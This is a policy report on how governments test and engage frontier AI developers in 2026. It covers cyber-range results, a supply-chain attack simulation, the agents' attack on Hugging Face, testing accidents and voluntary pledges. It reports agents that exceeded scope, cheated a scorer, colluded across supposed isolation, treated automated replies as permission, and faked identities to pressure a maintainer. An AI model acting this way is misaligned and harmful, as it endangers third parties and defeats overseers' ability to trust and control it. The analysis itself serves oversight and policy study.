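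AISI expected its hardest range, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted way in. Models started without login details on a machine connected to the network and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

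AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78% under the same conditions. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

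The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. No security team was watching the network. A fault in the router's setup also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. However, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which a government needs to know if its goal concerns marginal risk from misuse.

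The government responded with advice. The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it urged them to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take systems offline if they can't be patched. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The prime minister saw the findings before saying publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the statement has not yet become policy.

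OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the results came out. It replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter safeguards, and that users needed an additional security review to get wider access. OpenAI may have seen the results before the launch, but it has not attributed any of these safeguards to them.

### Attacks nobody asked for

AISI has also tested whether models attack targets outside their assigned task. In September it published results from a simulation in which a model could carry out a supply-chain attack by inserting malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally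 block this behaviour.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when its written reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on agents to ask before taking risky actions should therefore make sure a person answers.

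AISI ran the tests before OpenAI released the model on 3 September but did not publish the results until 28 September. There is no documented change at OpenAI as a result of the tests. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop such attacks, and advised that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

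*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood learned in six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not intend the research model for production, so rules that begin at release would not have covered those copies.

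The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many stated in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack took part. The investigators also concluded that the impossible tasks had contributed to the behaviour.

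The investigators could reach these conclusions partly because they went back after the two days originally planned. During their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample couldn't show what share of agents took part, because it left out those that didn't. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and confirmed that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

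On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published its requirements for a thorough investigation. The table compares the main ones, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
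| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps; no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. A government deciding whether to restrict OpenAI's internal use of its models would need answers to most of these questions.

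The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts and about 1.2 million message-board entries. Wijk and colleagues report that it made errors they took some time to catch and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They could check the main counts more easily than its summaries of why agents acted as they did, so the account of motives is less certain.

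OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the 91-page outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside work, but the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. There is no documented case of OpenAI fixing something because of their findings.

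### How an evaluation can mislead

Evaluators can underestimate a model if they give it too little time or computing power. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. In the Zero Energy results, all eleven of GPT-6 Astra's runs succeeded, with a median time of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, at least six would have failed, and the recorded success rate would have been 45% at most.

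A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation. The signs of a test are hard to hide. In an experiment described in April, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

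Test awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. An agent that treats its surroundings as fictional may attack targets it would leave alone if it treated them as real. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the true rate of bad behaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

Tests also stop being informative when models become too good for them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three incompatible time horizons. A simplified example shows how one set of results can support very different figures. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take a person 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them, which is odds of 4 to 1. The horizon is the length at which the odds fall to 1 to 1, so evaluators have to extrapolate:

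> horizon = 16 hours × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of doublings in task length needed to bring the odds down to 1 to 1

If the odds halve with each doubling, n is 2 and the horizon is 64 hours. If they fall by a factor of four, the horizon is 32 hours, and if they fall by a factor of 1.4, it is about 278 hours. The suite has no tasks long enough to show which rate is right.

Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, by doing something prohibited or out of scope to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 60 of 100 runs, cheats successfully in 12 and fails in 28. Its score is 72% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 68% if evaluators discard the cheating runs. Officials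 who set a threshold need to say which score they mean. Successful cheating may be highly relevant to a threshold for dangerous capability, because criminals wouldn't follow the evaluation's rules.

Some behaviour appears only after a review has ended. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it gave staff wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A longer review would help, but no review before use can reproduce months of work on live systems. Developers therefore also need to keep monitoring a model once it is in use.

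Even a correct finding may achieve nothing if nobody has to act on it. When OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, its safety framework required the company to have safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised attacks by the model itself. METR's and AISI's findings came with no comparable obligation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a follow-up to each embedded assessment, listing which recommendations they will adopt and how. This would let outsiders see which recommendations a developer had declined, though it would not force the developer to adopt them.

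### Money, staff and delay

Building a good test costs far more than running it. If AISI's median costs are typical, the 23 completed Astra runs on Zero Energy together used less than $7,000 of computing. The range took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. AISI must now build another because two models solve this one every time, so it can compare their capability only by speed and cost.

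Investigating a large incident uses more computing. The METR and Redwood team used about $400,000 in API credits in six days, which OpenAI provided free. A public body would need a substantial budget to avoid depending on the company for these credits. The American centre's entire annual budget of $10 million would cover the credits for 25 such investigations. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times that budget, although donors may pay the money over several years.

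Developers also contribute staff time. OpenAI's researchers answered questions and assembled several datasets during what Wijk and colleagues called an unusually busy period. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many hours its staff spent on these assessments, so claims that the burden is heavy or light are hard to check.

There is little evidence that outside testing delays releases. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview, and AISI tested pre-release versions of both Astra models. OpenAI might have launched earlier without these tests, but it has not said so. The best-documented delay came from the Hugging Face incident, an accident in OpenAI's own testing. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that the incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

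### Accidents during testing

The Hugging Face attack was the largest of several accidents in which models under test reached real systems.

| Who ran the tests | How the models reached outsiders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of their test environment | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, using tests built by a partner | A configuration error connected the tests to the internet | Four incidents, including unauthorised access to three organisations |
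| Meta | A configuration error gave a model internet access | The model compromised another company's systems |
| AISI | AISI allowed internet access on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

In Anthropic's case, Claude had been told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. On 4 August, the day AISI's accident became public, a second testing firm also reported new cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

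AISI's accident is the best documented. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

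Nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 were affected (21%), as was one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI also discovered that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, although a few agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

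Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI said it used these settings to measure what a capable attacker could do and that they were common practice, but conceded that it had not reconsidered them quickly enough as models improved. The criticism is fair, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests in real time and had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

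AISI has made the most extensive documented response to any of these findings. It has committed to tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that every task has a permitted solution, and it asked METR to review the incident. Most of the other accidents happened in developers' own tests, so excluding outside evaluators would not have prevented them. A government that arranges evaluation access can instead require the same precautions of everyone who tests a model with its safeguards off.

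Those precautions make the tests less accurate. AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which protects outsiders but also deprives the models of tools and information that a real attacker could download. The models still solved the range. If a future model fails under the same conditions, AISI will have to work out whether it would also have failed with the internet on.

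## Engaging developers: requests, agreements and pledges

A government that learns of a weakness in a model will often begin by asking the developer to fix it. Officials can do this without a statute, and they can request things that few statutes cover, such as a change in how a company trains its next model. Whether the company agrees and follows through depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

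### Forms of engagement

Engagement ranges from a telephone call to a signed public document. The forms differ mainly in how much outsiders can see.

| Form | Example from 2026 | Who can tell whether the developer complied |
|---|---|---|
| Private request | The White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | Officials and the developer |
| Information sharing | A federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | The participants |
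| Joint fixing of flaws | Anthropic built a new classifier for Fable 5 and federal evaluators tested it | The developer and the testers |
| Written agreement | The terms on which the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic | Anyone who has the text and access to the company |
| Public pledge | The White House Accord of September | Anyone, if the pledge is specific and the evidence is public |

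A private request is the quickest to make and the hardest for outsiders to check. A written agreement gives both sides the same text, but the public may never see it. The Commerce Department negotiated its terms with Anthropic in private, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises this for leaving the next company without clear guidance.

### Why a developer would comply

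Reputation matters because AI companies compete for the same researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who were drawn by one of its responsible practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will get them hired, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Such praise could still put real pressure on rivals.

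The federal government is also a significant customer for many developers, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and it can punish developers as well as reward them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, while the Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with the company. A developer therefore can't be sure that cooperating with one department will protect it from another.

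In return, officials can warn a company early if they learn that attackers have found a way round its safeguards, or if they have intelligence about flaws in the software it uses. Sharing information also has risks for the company. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that a court could later order participants in the federal clearinghouse to hand over vulnerability data.

A company may also want its rivals to accept the same burden. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An agreement covering every major developer can secure measures that none would adopt alone. Each developer would still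 gain by quietly breaking the agreement, so it has to include a way to verify compliance.

Finally, a developer may comply to avoid a worse outcome. De Mooy (2026) thinks the labs have probably calculated that resisting the White House would harm them more than complying would (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers may also join a voluntary scheme to forestall stricter regulation, a motive the Council on Foreign Relations has attributed to US labs.

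### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's order of June 2026 draws on most of these motives. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a framework with developers. As published in the Federal Register, the order provides for three steps:

1. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
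2. **Access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
3. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get early access.

The government's 30-day window ends when partners get the model, even if the public doesn't have it yet. If the government used the whole window and partners then had exclusive access for another 30 days, ordinary customers would wait 60 days. According to Fenwick, an earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days.

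The framework provides evaluation access, but the order does not specify what happens if the government's tests go badly. Officials could ask for stronger safeguards or a smaller group of partners, but the order gives them no criteria for deciding and no power to require either.

The choice of partners matters because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a powerful model first can search its own systems for flaws while its competitors wait. The order separately directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If funded, this help could address the complaint that Anthropic's Project Glasswing left out most defenders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse it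 must run.

The clause on licensing provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department's use of export-control law against Fable 5 ten days later was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the clause but did not break its wording. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue on the basis of the clause.

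Because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, notes that they can find out only by engaging with the government. Secrecy therefore pushes developers into the framework. It also makes the framework harder to follow from inside a company because, as a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out, most lab employees have no security clearance.

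De Mooy cites encryption export rules as a precedent for less secrecy. Those rules long used a published threshold, key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A public screen based on computing power or capability could work the same way for AI.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The White House acted before the framework was due. On 26 June, five weeks before that deadline and two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. At their request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

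The request delayed general access by about two weeks. It was less disruptive than the Fable 5 order because nobody lost a model they were already using. Its benefit is unknown. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published what officials learned or whether the company changed any safeguards as a result. No one has published how many flaws, if any, the partners fixed during the delay.

In mid-July CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces the report, cites two people familiar with the matter. One source said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. Another said Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse, would put the White House in charge of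 approving companies for access.

A White House official denied this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The order partly supports both accounts. It describes joint selection of partners, which is more than the official conceded but less than a government veto. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches but has no role in deciding who gets a model. If the anonymous sources are right, the administration went further than its own order.

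### Is it a licensing system?

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now sets the standards models must meet and decides who gets early access to them and when companies may release them. He thinks that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one.

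Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power of this kind. He objects to a power without public rules, disclosure or access to the courts. A president could give one political party's committee early access before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor launch. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model says. Conner presents these as possibilities and documents no case in which they happened.

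The "licensing" label is only partly accurate. A licensing system needs a standard, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The classified benchmark could supply the standard, and the Fable 5 order showed that a penalty was possible. The reported green light for GPT-5.6 looks like an approval. But no law requires a developer to apply, and there is no public record of the government refusing a launch under the finished framework. The system also does not reach Chinese developers. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 17 July, and the model largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to the CNBC report. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that delays confined to American companies could help their Chinese competitors.

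The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose institute depends on developers' consent to test new models.

### When a request stops being voluntary

Officials can ask politely and still leave a company little choice. A rough model of the company's decision helps separate persuasion from pressure. Let *c* be the cost of complying and *b* the benefit, such as goodwill or useful intelligence. Let *p* be the chance that refusing brings an order, and *L* the loss that an order would cause. A company that considers only its own interests complies if

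> *c* < *b* + *p* × *L*

If *c* is smaller than *b*, the company would have agreed without any threat, so its consent is voluntary in the ordinary sense. If it agrees only because of *p* × *L*, the threat secured its consent.

Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $50 million, cooperation is worth $20 million to it, and an order would cost it $400 million. Agreeing to a request for the delay has a net cost of $30 million, so the developer complies only if it thinks the chance of an order is above 7.5% (30/400). A company that put the chance at 2% would refuse. If it then saw a rival lose two models to an order and raised its estimate to 20%, it would agree to the same request.

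The figures are invented, but the pattern fits OpenAI's position in June, when it reluctantly gave up an open launch two weeks after the Fable 5 order. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A company that hears this will treat the next request as the stage before an order. Still, OpenAI might have agreed anyway to keep officials' goodwill, so its consent does not prove coercion.

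American law draws a similar line where speech is involved. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat. Courts consider the wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Fable 5 order showed the government's power. The wording of the request is harder to judge because nobody has published it. A court would first have to decide how far releasing a model counts as speech.

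A request backed by a threat can still prevent harm, and a government with good evidence of danger may be right to make one. But it can protect the developer less than a formal order would, because there may be no written finding to dispute, no expiry date and nothing for a court to set aside. The public also can't tell whether officials had a good reason. Officials could avoid much of this by putting the request in writing, with a reason and an end date, and publishing it once the danger has passed. This would add little delay, since a page of reasons takes an afternoon to write.

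### The 2023 commitments

Public pledges have a longer record than private requests. In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, helping outsiders report flaws and publishing models' limitations.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

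The scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it would get zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because there is no comparison group and the signatories might have published the same information without signing. But the low score for security shows a flaw in the commitments' design. They did not require companies to show how they had complied, so outsiders could not tell a broken promise from one kept without disclosure.

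### A withdrawn pledge and a new accord

A company can also withdraw a pledge. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model, but in February 2026 it adopted a new safety policy without that promise. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

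Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when developers are under most pressure to cut corners. The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead. Any government that had relied on the old promise had no remedy.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

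The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor can look at evidence that a company would not publish. How much this helps depends on what the auditor may examine and who sees the results. Two months is too short to judge whether the signatories have kept their word.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a much longer test of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American trade association responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members had to adopt principles and management practices on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours. It could expel members that fell short, but did not do so in the programme's first decade.

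*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. After adjusting for each plant's size and type of production, they found that members' plants improved no faster than the others and, if anything, more slowly.

*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study covering 1988 to 2001, tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One explanation is that members benefited from the programme's good name whether or not they spent money on cleaner production. Membership may also have reassured regulators and neighbours who would otherwise have put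 more pressure on members.

The programme did better on accidents. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Companies likely had more reason of their own to follow the advice on accidents, because accidents destroy their equipment and injure their staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

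If AI developers behave as chemical companies did, pledges should work best where a failure would hurt the company itself. For example, a company whose model weights are stolen loses a valuable secret. Pledges should work worst where the victims are strangers and nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. The analogy is limited because a few companies build frontier models and the press watches them closely, while thousands of chemical plants attracted little attention. That scrutiny makes breaking a pledge more embarrassing for an AI company, but only if somebody can tell that the company broke it.

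### Delays that developers imposed on themselves

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without a legal order. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, attributed the company's slowdown to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It also kept a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard.

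These steps took computing power and staff as well as time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost".

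When OpenAI described its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Amodei changed course in September, and on 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by January.

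UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters. Smaller-scale research continues, so the pause will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones.

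Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, though he calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

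Outsiders also can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. That weakens the claim that Anthropic made a new sacrifice in November, but it makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

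These delays are better evidence of developers' willingness to restrain themselves than of governments' ability to influence them. OpenAI acted after a public disaster, and neither company has said that officials asked it to pause. The delays do show that a developer will sometimes accept a loss. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

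### The case for engagement

The best argument for engagement is that it can influence decisions that other instruments affect late or not at all. The delays affected training runs, internal security and the use of one model to build another, all before anything went on sale. Few existing laws would let an official order such changes. A developer that cooperates can also choose the remedy. Its engineers know which safeguard they can strengthen without breaking the product, whereas an official with an export-control order could only cut off access for a whole class of users.

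Engagement is also fast. The White House obtained the limited preview of GPT-5.6 without a hearing, a new statute or an established procedure. Engagement needs relatively few government staff, because the developer does most of the work. For a government with a small evaluation centre, it may be the only way to get anything done within days.

The weaknesses of engagement come from the same dependence on the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Engagement can only affect whether they are willing, and Anthropic's revised policy shows how competition can erode that willingness. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part in the federal framework.

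Reviewing a model by agreement also does not make its developer accountable. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, which lets officials and companies exchange information, from accountability, which usually needs transparency, a standard and an independent check on whether the company met it. The GPT-5.6 preview had a review but no published standard or result.

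A government can improve a pledge by asking for terms that an outsider can check, without making the pledge law. Anthropic's delay would be a good place to start. Before the next delay, the company could give an outside evaluator its original training schedule and a list of the security and alignment conditions it intends to meet. When training begins, the evaluator would publish the length of the delay and which conditions the company had met. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic, so this would take little extra effort. The company could still start training early, but officials, customers and rivals would find out.

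## Comparing expected effects and costs: a worked example

A restriction may prevent more harm than an agreement with the developer, but it also takes a useful product away from more people. To choose between them, a government has to use the same scale to measure the harm each prevents and the costs it imposes. Officials who write ordinary regulations already do this through appraisal, or benefit-cost analysis, and the method works for AI with some adjustments.

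### The method in official guidance

British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which covers regulations as well as public spending. US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Their instructions are in Circular A-4, which the Biden administration rewrote in 2023. In Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump ordered officials to bring back the 2003 version. The order also makes agencies offset the cost of new regulations, but its definition of "regulation" excludes national security regulations. The export controls on Fable 5 would presumably have fallen under that exclusion.

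The method begins with a **baseline**, which is what would happen without the measure. HM Treasury keeps this "business as usual" option on the shortlist even if it fails to meet the objective, so that officials can compare the other options with it. In AI the baseline changes quickly. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as AISI found in July, officials should compare a year-long restriction on one company's model with a year in which attackers get a similar tool about halfway through.

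Officials then estimate the **share of harm** that each measure would prevent. People who propose a measure tend to overstate its benefits and understate its cost and duration, which HM Treasury calls optimism bias. The Treasury tells officials to correct for this using the errors in their own past forecasts. Hardly anyone has a record of past forecasts about AI restrictions, so a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a precise correction.

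The **costs** should cover everyone affected, not just the agency in charge. For a restriction they include:

- the benefits that ordinary users lose;
- the flaws that defenders would have found with the model;
- delay to the release and to products that depend on it;
- the time of officials, evaluators and the developer's staff;
- the cost of restricting models that were safe.

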